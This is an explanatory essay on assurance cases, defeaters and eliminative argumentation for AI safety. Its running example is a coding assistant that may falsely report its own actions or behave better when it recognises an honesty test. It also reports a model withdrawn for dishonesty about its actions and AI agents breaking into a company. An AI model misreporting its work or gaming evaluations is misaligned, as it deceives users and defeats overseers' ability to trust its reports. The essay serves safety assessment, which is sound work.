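# Eliminative induction, defeaters and confidence in AI assurance arguments

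## Assurance cases, defeaters and two kinds of induction

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The practice developed in industries where a failure can kill people or do great damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and the automotive industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it.

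An assurance case consists of a claim, a body of evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) sketches a small case whose top claim is that a piece of software works correctly. This claim is supported by a subclaim that the engineers have tested the software adequately. The evidence for the subclaim is the test results and a description of how the engineers chose the tests and how much the tests cover. Version records also support the top claim by confirming that the software in use is the software that the engineers tested. Without those records, even perfect test results would prove little. Real cases are far larger, and the testing part alone may need dozens of items.

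The organisation responsible for the system normally writes the assurance case. According to Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, the organisation usually assesses the hazards, chooses controls against them, puts the controls in place and documents all of this, together with evidence that the controls are adequate. An assessor reads the document and must decide whether the controls are adequate.

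AI developers came to the method late. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed it for the most capable general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included it in their safety frameworks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

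Governments have a further reason to ask because companies still judge their own systems. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons, listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of safety evidence before release. Developers apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability limit, though InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves enforcement open.

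Who should review an AI safety case is less settled. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) want challengers both inside and outside the developer whose explicit job is to find flaws. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's guidelines several senior managers review the case and each can veto the training run, but all the reviewers it names are insiders. Hired outsiders may not be fully independent either. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that remark and also that the governor's expert panel advised California to consider assigning evaluations to auditors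 itself.

### A coding assistant that reports its own work

An AI coding assistant writes and runs software for a user, then reports what it did. Its developer might claim that these reports are truthful in deployment. The evidence would consist of honesty tests, audits of the assistant's action logs, studies of the model's internals, user complaints and training records.

OpenAI faced this question with a real model in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. For the imagined assistant, none of the five lines of evidence settles the claim. Users complain only about the false reports they notice, for instance, and an auditor can read only what the logs contain.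 Whoever must approve the assistant has to judge how much confidence the five can justify together.

### Why favourable results can mislead

According to Rushby, the main objection to assurance cases is confirmation bias. People tend to seek information that confirms a belief and neglect information that might refute it, and someone writing a case for a claim has already taken a side. The result can be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

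Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could fall into this trap, because many of them call a model safe on the basis that its developer looked for problems at the point of deployment and found none. Aerospace engineers also test engines, but the tests are only one part of their argument for an engine's safety, which rests on decisions made throughout its development. Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, draws a harsher conclusion from the same worry. He thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair defense of the method, but it does not justify a case whose authors collected only favorable evidence.

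Rushby's remedy is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. But reviewers can do little if none of the evidence was gathered under the condition that matters. Suppose the developer gives the coding assistant a short task that cannot succeed, asks what happened, and gets a truthful answer in each of a hundred runs. This is fair evidence that the assistant misreports less than 3% of the time under those conditions. If the rate were 3% and the runs were independent, a hundred truthful answers in a row would occur only about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

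Suppose the assistant misreports mainly at the end of long sessions. The hundred tests were all short, and a thousand more like them would make the estimate for short tasks more precise without strengthening the claim about deployment. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic raised a similar doubt in November 2026 about single-prompt tests, which may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may answer the first question properly but give harmful information later, after the user has gradually changed the context.

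Repeating a test can reveal that an earlier result was a mistake, and it can narrow a statistical estimate for the population the tester sampled. But a larger sample of the same kind cannot show whether that population is the one the claim is about.

### Counting instances and eliminating alternatives

Graydon uses "induction" for arguments whose conclusion is likely but not certain. In enumerative induction, the familiar form, a generalisation gains support as more instances agree with it. Francis Bacon attacked this method in the *Novum Organum* (1620) for reaching conclusions from too few facts, and proposed a procedure of comparison instead.

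Bacon's example is heat. The investigator first lists instances in which heat is present, such as the rays of the summer sun and lightning, next lists closely similar cases that lack heat, and finally lists cases in which heat is present to different degrees. The investigator looks for a property that is always present when heat is present, always absent when heat is absent, and increases and decreases with it. Bacon also required the property to be a special case of some more general property. The investigator eliminates any candidate that fails one of these conditions. On this view, support for a generalisation grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it holds, regardless of how often the observation is repeated in each, and one counterexample refutes the generalisation. Bacon left no method for grading this support. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later supplied one,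 using an ordered series of tests.

An engineer could fill in the same tables for the coding assistant, listing sessions in which it misreported, very similar sessions in which it did not, and sessions in which misreports were more or less frequent. If misreports are as common in short sessions as in long ones, session length does not explain them.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein introduced induction by elimination into the theory of assurance cases in *Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. They hold that a claim is justified only to the extent that someone has eliminated the reasons for doubting it. A successful test is therefore "by itself, meaningless" until the author of the case states which doubt it removes.

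Anyone who reasons with probabilities will want to resist the word "meaningless", because a passed test raises the probability of a claim whenever the test was more likely to pass if the claim was true than if it was false. But judging how likely the test was to pass if the claim was false requires some idea of the ways it could be false. This is more or less the list of doubts that the SEI authors ask for, so the two positions are closer in practice than "meaningless" suggests.

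Elimination has its own weakness, since it addresses only the doubts that somebody has thought of. Goodenough and colleagues concede that further doubts are always possible, but argue that every safety case is open to revision anyway and that a written list lets a reviewer see which doubts were considered.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of inference might fail. The idea comes from the study of defeasible reasoning, whose conclusions can be revised when new information arrives. One of its sources is the philosopher John Pollock, whom Rushby credits with defining rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Rushby credits later writers with adding undermining defeaters.

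One argument from the SEI work illustrates all three: Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The inference rests on the rule that if something is a bird, it can fly.

- A **rebutting defeater** is a reason to think that the claim itself is false. Tweety turns out to be a penguin, and penguins do not fly.
- An **undermining defeater** is a reason to doubt that the evidence is what its author takes it to be. Tweety is actually a bat, so the premise that Tweety is a bird was wrong from the start.
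- An **undercutting defeater** is a condition under which the premises could be true and the conclusion still not follow. Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but Tweety is a juvenile. The premise stands, and whether Tweety can fly is now uncertain.

A session in which the coding assistant reported that all tests had passed, when it had run none, would be a rebutting defeater. Discovering that the logging software had dropped some of the assistant's actions would undermine the audit of the logs. The possibility that the model recognises an honesty test and behaves better when it does would be an undercutting defeater. The honesty-test results would then be genuine, but they would not establish that the model is truthful in deployment, and checking them more carefully would not reveal the problem. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines for training recommend that developers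 track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

Rushby does not find the taxonomy very helpful. He cares more that reviewers have some systematic way of challenging each step, and that the case records the challenges and replies. He has a point, because reviewers can argue at length about which label a doubt deserves. Even so, the labels give the search an order. The SEI authors look for counterexamples to each claim, reasons why each item of evidence might not be valid, and conditions under which each rule of inference would not hold.

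When a case author finds a defeater, they try to show that it is false, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. A long list of dismissed doubts does not guarantee quality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look stronger than it is, and recommends a written rationale for each doubt, especially when the case author dismisses it.

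### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Whether one false report defeats the case for the coding assistant depends on how the developer worded the claim. A single counterexample refutes "The assistant always reports truthfully" but not "The assistant misreports less than once in a thousand uses." The figure of one in a thousand describes the assistant's behaviour. It is easily confused with the developer's confidence that the claim is true, which is a separate quantity that depends on the argument and the evidence. After long observation, a developer might be nearly certain that an assistant misreports less than once in ten uses, yet have almost no grounds for saying that it misreports less than once in a million.

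Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a claim to confidence in a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty. If that record is a guide, the forecaster can add that confidence in the forecast is 95%. The 95% applies to the forecasting process and the reasons behind it, whatever the forecast is. A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all is very strong, and confidence in it may be low. The same evidence may justify more confidence in the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than some percentage, but somebody must then accept the harm that this claim allows.

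The two quantities also enter separately into an estimate of risk. Rushby calls a system fault-free if it satisfies all the claims made for it, so that it can fail only if it contains a fault. From this he derives

P(failure on a use) = P(failure on a use | system faulty) × (1 − P(system fault-free)).

The last term reflects the confidence gained from assurance. Early nuclear regulators in effect set that confidence at zero and required enough testing to show that even a faulty system would fail less than once in a thousand demands. If they had accepted a confidence of 0.9 that the system was fault-free, they could have reached the same result with much less testing, by testing only to one failure in a hundred demands (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). Rushby admits that the formula is a simplification, because a full treatment must justify treating the two beliefs separately.

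Confusing them can lead to absurd demands. Guidance for commercial aircraft mentions a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. If we assume that any fault will cause a failure, the formula turns this into a required confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the system has no faults, which Rushby dismisses as completely implausible.

AI safety cases can also state a target without stating how confident anyone should be that the system meets it. The case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a top-level claim with a target of 1 in 10,000. Its table of defeaters lists as an open doubt that the authors have neither derived that number nor assessed confidence that the system meets it.

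## How eliminative argumentation records and removes doubts

Eliminative argumentation is a way of building an assurance case around doubts about its claims, including unresolved ones. Researchers at the SEI developed it between 2012 and 2015, first calling it eliminative induction. In a conventional case, the author attaches evidence directly to a claim. In eliminative argumentation, the author first writes down what could make the claim false and then looks for evidence against those possibilities, so the evidence supports the claim only indirectly.

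The argument's author draws it as a **confidence map**, a diagram of claims, defeaters, evidence and inference rules (the general statements that lead from evidence to claim). The author starts with a claim and lists its rebutting defeaters. For each defeater, the author chooses evidence that would show it to be false, then asks why that evidence might be invalid and when the inference rule would fail. The answers are new, more specific doubts, which the author handles in the same way. Goodenough and colleagues call this **doubt refinement**. A branch ends with a shaded circle when the author judges that no further doubt about it is credible. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) write "OK" instead, and label a doubt "residual" when it is accepted without further argument.

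### The keypad example

Goodenough and colleagues at the SEI use the worked example of a medical device whose users enter its settings on a keypad. The top claim is that the designers have dealt with the entry errors that a keypad can cause. They suggest three ways the design could still cause errors: a user presses two keys at once, different users read the markings differently, or a single press registers twice ("key bounce"). A conventional case would cover the same three points but leave unstated the rule that connects them to the claim, namely that if the designers have dealt with every design error they identified, they have dealt with entry errors from the keypad. Writing the rule down makes it easier to see its weak point, which is that the designers may have missed an error. This possibility is added to the map as an undercutting defeater.

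The example then develops the doubt about markings in full, starting from the claim that the keypad markings are unambiguous. It would count against this claim if experts found an ambiguity in the design, or if users made mistakes because they misread a key. The manufacturer has evidence against both possibilities, from a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. A conventional case would stop there, but the confidence map adds six more specific doubts about how this evidence could be misleading.

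| Doubt | What it attacks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The experts reviewed a design that is not the current one | The review results | Removed |
| The review process was deficient | The inference from the review | Removed |
| The logs are inaccurate | The user logs | Removed |
| There were too few trials to meet every situation that exposes an ambiguity | The inference from the logs | Removed |
| The users were atypical | The inference from the logs | Standing |
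| The conditions of use were atypical | The inference from the logs | Standing |

Only these six of the map's eight defeaters count, because they are its leaves, the points where the branches end. The other two are the general doubts about ambiguity and user error that began the analysis, and the six specific doubts have replaced them. If the review was sound and covered the current design, the worry that a review would find ambiguities is resolved. Counting the general doubts as well would count the same worry twice. With four of the six removed, the authors write their confidence in the claim as 4|6, read "four out of six".

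Whether such a count can measure confidence is a separate question, and the authors call the total "not so interesting". Anyone can raise it by splitting one doubt into two. The authors care more about the remaining doubts, because these explain why confidence is incomplete. Whoever is responsible for the device can then decide whether removing them is worth the effort. The manufacturer might, for example, run trials with ordinary ward staff on a busy night shift. The coding assistant's hundred tests were all short, and the doubt about users also remains, because the people who wrote the test prompts may not resemble its users.

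The argument depends heavily on the decision to stop pursuing a doubt. The map gives a reason for dismissing only one of the four removed doubts, that the review followed accepted practice for reviews of this kind. The other three have no further evidence beneath them. If both doubts about the review were gone for good, the review alone would establish the claim, and who used the keypad during the trials would hardly matter. The authors think it does matter, so "removed" must mean that they see no point in pursuing the doubt further, which is weaker than "refuted".

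### What a successful test contributes

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, use a tiny program to explain why a test is relevant to a claim only if it removes a doubt about it. The program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that none of them contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that causes a failure every time the block runs. The possibility of such an error in each block is a rebutting defeater, so there are four. One successful test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 and removes three of them. Repeating that test removes no more, so on this view the repetition is irrelevant to the claim. Only a successful test that runs block 3 would remove the remaining defeater.

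Eliminative argumentation applies the same reasoning to statistical testing. Suppose the doubt is that testers have seen more than one failure in 15,000 tests. A run of 15,000 successes removes that doubt, and another 15,000 add no confidence, even though a larger sample usually narrows an estimate. To get credit for the extra tests, the author has to state a stricter claim, with a lower failure rate, that the first 15,000 left in doubt.

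A test result must also be sound before it can remove a doubt. Goodenough and colleagues list some typical doubts about test results: the method for judging success or failure may be wrong, the results may belong to another version of the system, and the record of which code ran may be inaccurate. The same doubts apply to the coding assistant, where a grader may have scored a false report as honest, or the developer may have changed the model since the test. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, notes that evidence of the same type shares such doubts, so an author does not have to identify them from scratch each time.

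Doubts need to be recorded and removed even when an argument rests on a mathematical proof. In *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, Goodenough and Weinstock (2015) take a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them, and ask whether the third side is 5, to within 0.02 and with 99% confidence. Pythagoras' theorem gives exactly 5, but the physical triangle may not match the one in the proof. Allowing an error of 0.02 in each side and one degree in the angle, they calculate that the third side is within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66%. The proof is valid but does not support the claim at the required confidence. Most of the error comes from the angle, so measuring the angle more precisely would strengthen the argument most.

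Sometimes a doubt turns out to be true. If a system occasionally fails in the cold, Goodenough and colleagues say engineers can either repair it or restrict the claim to temperatures above freezing and tell users not to operate it below that. Goodenough adds that engineers may be able to show that the reported failure was not a failure. Otherwise they have to accept less confidence, for instance by reopening a doubt they had counted as removed. A developer who caught the coding assistant misreporting long sessions could restrict the claim to short ones, but the restriction would achieve little if users kept running long sessions and believing the reports.

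### Reports from practice

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system that is certified for safety-critical uses, including in road vehicles. Between 2010 and 2016 the company prepared six assurance cases for it, all of which satisfied the auditors. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company's engineers used the SEI method for the 2018 certification and found more than twenty problems they had previously missed. They fixed some of these at once. Others required changes to the company's processes, so it sent the certification body thirteen requests, admitting a shortfall in each and giving a plan to correct it.

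One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automated code check when they submit a change for review. In earlier years the safety engineers had asked whether programmers followed the rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the engineers instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when the process had not been followed. Some programmers answered that when a reviewer sent a change back for revision, the author did not always publish new results with the revised version. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report. The engineers challenged the document that tells customers about safety-related bugs in the same way, and discovered that it sometimes went out late.

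Hobbs attributes the discoveries to inverting the question in this way. He may well be right, but then asking the staff bluntly, without any diagram, could also have found many of the same problems. He concedes that ordinary audits could have found every example he gives, but says that they did not. The company compared the 2018 case only with its own earlier ones, and a seventh review of the same product might have found something new whatever the method.

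Diemert and Joyce published a practitioners' paper in 2020 on seven industrial systems. Both work for Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that assesses safety risks and makes software for drawing assurance arguments. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) summarises the paper. Four of the systems were automotive, two were for rail and one was for industrial control. The maps ranged from 14 to 513 items. Diemert and Joyce reported that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped with independent safety assessment. But they presented their lessons informally, and the complete cases are not public, so outsiders cannot check what they found with the method.

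Viger and colleagues sought firmer evidence in a study where three engineers from the same company and a doctoral student built an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, from damage by its own beams. The team worked from public documents, spent 91.9 working days on the case, and recorded 105 defeaters. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the case. They confirmed ten relevant doubts that the documents did not cover in detail, and found six that the team had missed or misjudged. Viger and colleagues calculate from this that the team had identified 94% of the relevant doubts (102 of 108).

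That percentage probably overstates how well the method works. A doubt counts as missed only if the CERN reviewers raised it, and they were looking at a list that the team had already drawn up. A doubt that occurred to neither group does not lower the score. Viger and colleagues expect worse results for less mature systems, since CERN had been running this one for years. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier account of the project by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes ten of the defeaters as exposing unmitigated risks. Viger and colleagues conclude only that the ten confirmed doubts are relevant and that the public documents did not detail them.

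All of these are users' own accounts, and apart from the QNX paper they come largely from a company that makes a tool for the method. The CERN experts whom Millet and colleagues thank for their review also co-wrote the later paper. The reports are still good evidence that engineers can apply eliminative argumentation to real products and find doubts worth acting on. But none of these projects had a second team assess the same system by a different method, so we don't know whether an equally careful review of another kind would have found as many.

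### How the method goes wrong

Some doubts are too vague to remove. In an example from Goodenough, engineers support a claim of reliability with an automated check of the source code that found no errors. The check may have missed some, but it is hard to say what evidence would answer a doubt this broad. He splits it into four narrower doubts: the tools may be unable to detect some errors, the engineers may have used them incorrectly, a person reviewing the possible errors may have overlooked a real one, or some of the code may never have been checked. An engineer can investigate each of these. The doubt that "the assistant may behave differently in deployment" should be split up in the same way, because session length, the tools available to the assistant and the model's ability to recognise a test each call for different evidence.

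An author can also fill a map with doubts that are easy to remove. Adding ten trivial doubts to the keypad example, all of them removed, would change 4|6 to 14|16 without resolving the worry about atypical users and conditions. Goodenough and colleagues concede that some defeaters are more likely than others and that their count ignores this. A long list doesn't prevent confirmation bias either. Diemert and colleagues observe that the author must then argue that the list is complete, for example from the experience of the people who searched and the method they used. The programmers at QNX knew of problems that the people who wrote the earlier cases did not, which is a reason to collect doubts from people other than the author.

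Refinement has no natural end either, because every answer to a doubt rests on something else that a reviewer can doubt. Goodenough and colleagues stop when no further doubt is credible, but credibility depends on who is judging, and an author with a deadline will probably reach that point sooner than an outside reviewer. Diemert and colleagues consider it impractical to demand that no doubt remain, because real systems almost always have doubts that nobody can resolve. A reviewer should therefore examine the points marked "OK" as critically as the doubts marked "residual", because the author chose to stop arguing at each "OK".

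This refinement produces large maps. A single claim about keypad markings, with two pieces of evidence, needed eight defeaters, and the map for the collider's protection system has just over 500 items. Five more engineers took two weeks to review that map for consistency and quality. Viger and colleagues report that the team had used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information, and reviewers could not tell whether the differences were deliberate. The original method did not let an author support a claim with subclaims, but practitioners have relaxed this rule because they find it useful to break a complex claim into parts that are easier to argue.

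The hardest doubts to follow on a map of this size are those that cross from one branch to another. Four people wrote the collider case, each taking one branch. One branch included the claim that the beam disposal equipment would safely absorb any losses. An abnormally dense beam could defeat that claim, and the equipment cannot control the beam's density. A colleague had addressed this doubt in another branch, by explaining how monitors check the beam. The team found six such connections, all beneath defeaters, by going through the branches together. The software helped them search the map and collapse parts of it, and it caught basic errors in the structure. But Millet and colleagues acknowledge that its automatic checks cannot ensure that an argument is sound and complete, so somebody still has to understand both branches well enough to connect them.

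## How Assurance 2.0 builds an argument and tests it with defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) starts from the reasons for thinking a claim true, rather than from the ways it could be false, as eliminative argumentation does. The person making the argument reasons from the evidence up to the claim, and anyone who doubts part of the argument attaches a defeater to that part. Robin Bloomfield works at Adelard, a London company that specialises in assurance, and John Rushby at SRI International, a research institute in California. They were responding to the complaint that assurance is slow and costly and holds up innovation. They propose making it more rigorous, which they admit may seem unexpected.

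An argument's rigour depends on the steps between the evidence and the top claim. A step is deductive if the claim above must be true whenever the claims below it are true, and inductive if the claims below only make it likely. Assurance cases often use inductive steps. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Their reason, given in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), is that if the claims below merely suggest the claim above, either the step is a fallacy or a claim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

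The conclusion of a deductive argument of this kind is no more certain than its premises, which need only be plausible enough to accept. But the steps from premises to conclusion must not add further uncertainty. Any uncertainty must be in the evidence, where someone can weigh it, or in residual doubts that the author has declared.

### Five blocks and their side-claims

An author builds the whole argument from five kinds of step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call blocks. A block generally has a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step holds. Logically, the side-claim is one more premise:

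(side-claim ∧ subclaims) ⊃ parent claim,

where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies". Bloomfield and Rushby give it a place of its own so that reviewers will look at it separately.

The developer of the coding assistant could use all five blocks in a small argument. Suppose long sessions make up at most a tenth of use, and the developer settles for showing that fewer than 5% of the assistant's reports are false. The evidence is that no false reports appeared in the hundred short tests with impossible tasks, an audit of a hundred short sessions with possible tasks, or an audit of twenty long sessions.

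| Block | What the step does | The step in this argument | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The assistant reports truthfully" becomes "fewer than 5% of its reports misstate what it did" | This is the kind of falsehood that matters to users |
| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | Under 5% overall follows from under 3% in short sessions and under 15% in long ones | Every session is either short or long |
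| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list | Under 3% in short sessions follows from under 3% on possible tasks and under 3% on impossible ones | Every short session involves one kind of task or the other |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about a different property or object | Under 3% on users' impossible tasks follows from a hundred truthful reports in tests | The assistant behaves with users as it does in tests |
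| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it measured | The test records establish that there were a hundred truthful reports | The graders could recognise a false report |

The calculation is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.2%. The author repeats the last two steps for each audit. The 15% figure for long sessions is high because twenty sessions are too few to support a lower one. At a rate of 15%, twenty truthful reports in a row would still occur about one time in twenty-five.

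Laid out like this, the argument is clearly weakest in the substitution's side-claim that the assistant behaves with users as it does in tests. Hardly anyone would dispute the calculation or the decomposition.

Bloomfield and Rushby bring evidence in through two steps because people easily confuse what they measured with what they want to know. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates this with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would save most aircraft. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine. Because the count covered only planes that had come back, it showed where a plane could be hit and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage.

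The method stops being strictly deductive when it substitutes a useful claim for a measured one, because a hundred truthful reports do not imply a rate below 3%. Someone has to judge whether the evidence is weighty enough, perhaps with a confirmation measure (a formula for how strongly evidence favours a claim), and then accept the useful claim as a premise for everything above it in the argument.

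*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two ways evidence can fall short. In "graduated" defeat, the weakness is a matter of degree. Tests cover only a sample, for example, and a developer can respond by running more of them or adding another kind of evidence. Having only twenty long sessions is a weakness of this kind, which Rushby asks the case's author to manage. In "noetic" defeat, something wrong or missing removes the basis of the evidence altogether, as when the tested software is not the software in use, or when the assistant recognises tests and behaves better in them. The case's author must eliminate defeaters of this kind.

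A substitution often depends on specialist knowledge, which Bloomfield and Rushby want to keep outside the diagram. They borrow an example from the safety researcher Michael Holloway, in which a father wants an assurance case that his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument is that Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. The father may still wonder whether these are the right four points. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists develop and review a separate "theory" of safe driving by young men. The argument would then cite the theory, with side-claims that it is credible and applies to Tim. The coding assistant needs a theory of how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. There is hardly an agreed one for language models, so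 the developer would have to defend the side-claim of credibility from scratch.

### How claims become true, unsupported or false

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if its argument is incomplete or if a challenge to it is unresolved. The values spread upward from the bottom of the argument by fixed rules.

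| Claim | Its value |
|---|---|
| A claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported, unless the author justifies it as an assumption, which counts as true |
| A claim about what the evidence measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| A useful claim drawn from a measured one | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
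| A claim that rests on other claims | True if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim with an exploratory defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim with an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

An exact defeater is the direct negation of the claim it targets. Any other defeater is exploratory and gives a reason for doubt without necessarily contradicting the claim. Each defeater can have an argument beneath it, so defeaters get their own values from the same rules. If the author has justified a defeater as a residual doubt, it counts as false and no longer blocks anything.

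A false subclaim leaves the claim above it unsupported but does not make that claim false. Suppose the assistant's true rate of false reports in short sessions is 3.5%. The subclaim of "under 3%" is then false, yet the overall rate is at most 0.9 × 3.5% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.65%, still below the target of 5%. The assistant may still meet the target even though the argument for it has failed. Concluding from the false subclaim that the assistant misses the target would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B".

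The rules check only whether the argument fits together. People must still judge whether each step is sound, and the method counts every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick a box for each step they accept, but chose defeaters because a defeater records the reason for the disagreement. As a result, a step that several reviewers examined and accepted looks the same as a step that nobody read. A developer could avoid this by keeping a separate record of who reviewed what.

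### What one open defeater does

Suppose a reviewer attaches a defeater to the substitution step for impossible tasks: "The assistant reports more truthfully in these tests than in users' sessions." Nobody has investigated the defeater, so it is unsupported, and that alone makes the claim above the substitution unsupported too. The claim about short sessions then loses its support, followed by the claim about all sessions and the top claim. The claim about long sessions is still true, but this does not restore support for the others.

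If the developer investigates and finds that the reviewer was right, none of these values changes. The assistant could be less truthful with users than in tests and still misreport less than 3% of the time, so a confirmed exploratory defeater also leaves the claim unsupported. However, the developer must now change the argument, and perhaps the assistant, rather than investigate as they would for an open defeater.

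If the reviewer was wrong, the developer can show it with a second-level defeater, a defeater aimed at another defeater. Here it would be the exact negation of the reviewer's: "The assistant does not report more truthfully in these tests than in users' sessions." The developer might support it with an audit of real sessions involving impossible tasks, in which false reports were no more common than in the tests. If the audit is convincing, the second-level defeater is true, the reviewer's defeater is false, and the top claim is true again. Another reviewer may then object that the audited logs are incomplete. Until someone answers that objection, the developer's reply is unsupported, and both the original defeater and the whole case are open again.

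A second-level defeater has to add something new. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against answering A with "not A" and "not A" with "not not A", which makes no progress. Here the audit is the new element. The reply is also an exact negation, which matters because, under the rules, a reply that only casts doubt on the reviewer's defeater would leave it unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim.

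Bloomfield and colleagues work through a simpler case, in which an electrician has fitted a new light. The light is OK if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A defeater challenges the side-claim that these three are enough, because each part might work now but soon fail. The argument's author refutes this for the bulb, which is a long-lasting LED, but has no argument about the switch or the wiring, so both the defeater and the top claim remain unsupported. Investigating the defeater has shown that "OK" was too vague. The author should add a concretion step saying that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time, and then argue for both parts. The author then marks the defeater as addressed and keeps it as a comment for later reviewers who may have the same worry.

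### Checking the argument by machine

Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas developed Clarissa/ASCE, a tool for the method that extends Adelard's existing software for drawing assurance cases. It checks that the diagram has a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or an accepted residual doubt. It can also translate the argument into a logic program for a system called s(CASP). Each step becomes a rule that proves the parent claim if the program can prove the subclaims and the side-claim, and can prove any attached defeater false. "Unproved" in the program corresponds to "unsupported" in the argument. A doubt that nobody has investigated can stop the proof, because failing to prove a defeater true does not prove it false.

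The Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing assurance cases, also lets users attach challenges, but its standard leaves experts to judge how far the effects of a successful challenge spread. Automatic rules are more consistent, which helps in a map of several hundred items. But Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2024 that the tool did not yet support reasoning in which claims can be false, so it could not yet apply all of their rules.

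The tool also does not analyze what the claims mean. When an author marks a defeater as exact, the software accepts this without checking it. Suppose the top claim is that the assistant reports truthfully, and someone marks "the assistant lies in long sessions" as its exact negation. Proving that the assistant does not lie in long sessions would then lead the tool to mark the top claim true, even if the assistant lies in short ones. Bloomfield and Rushby have been exploring the use of language models to make the wording of claims more consistent, which might reduce such mistakes. A person would still have to check that the new wording means the same as the old.

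### A wholly negative argument

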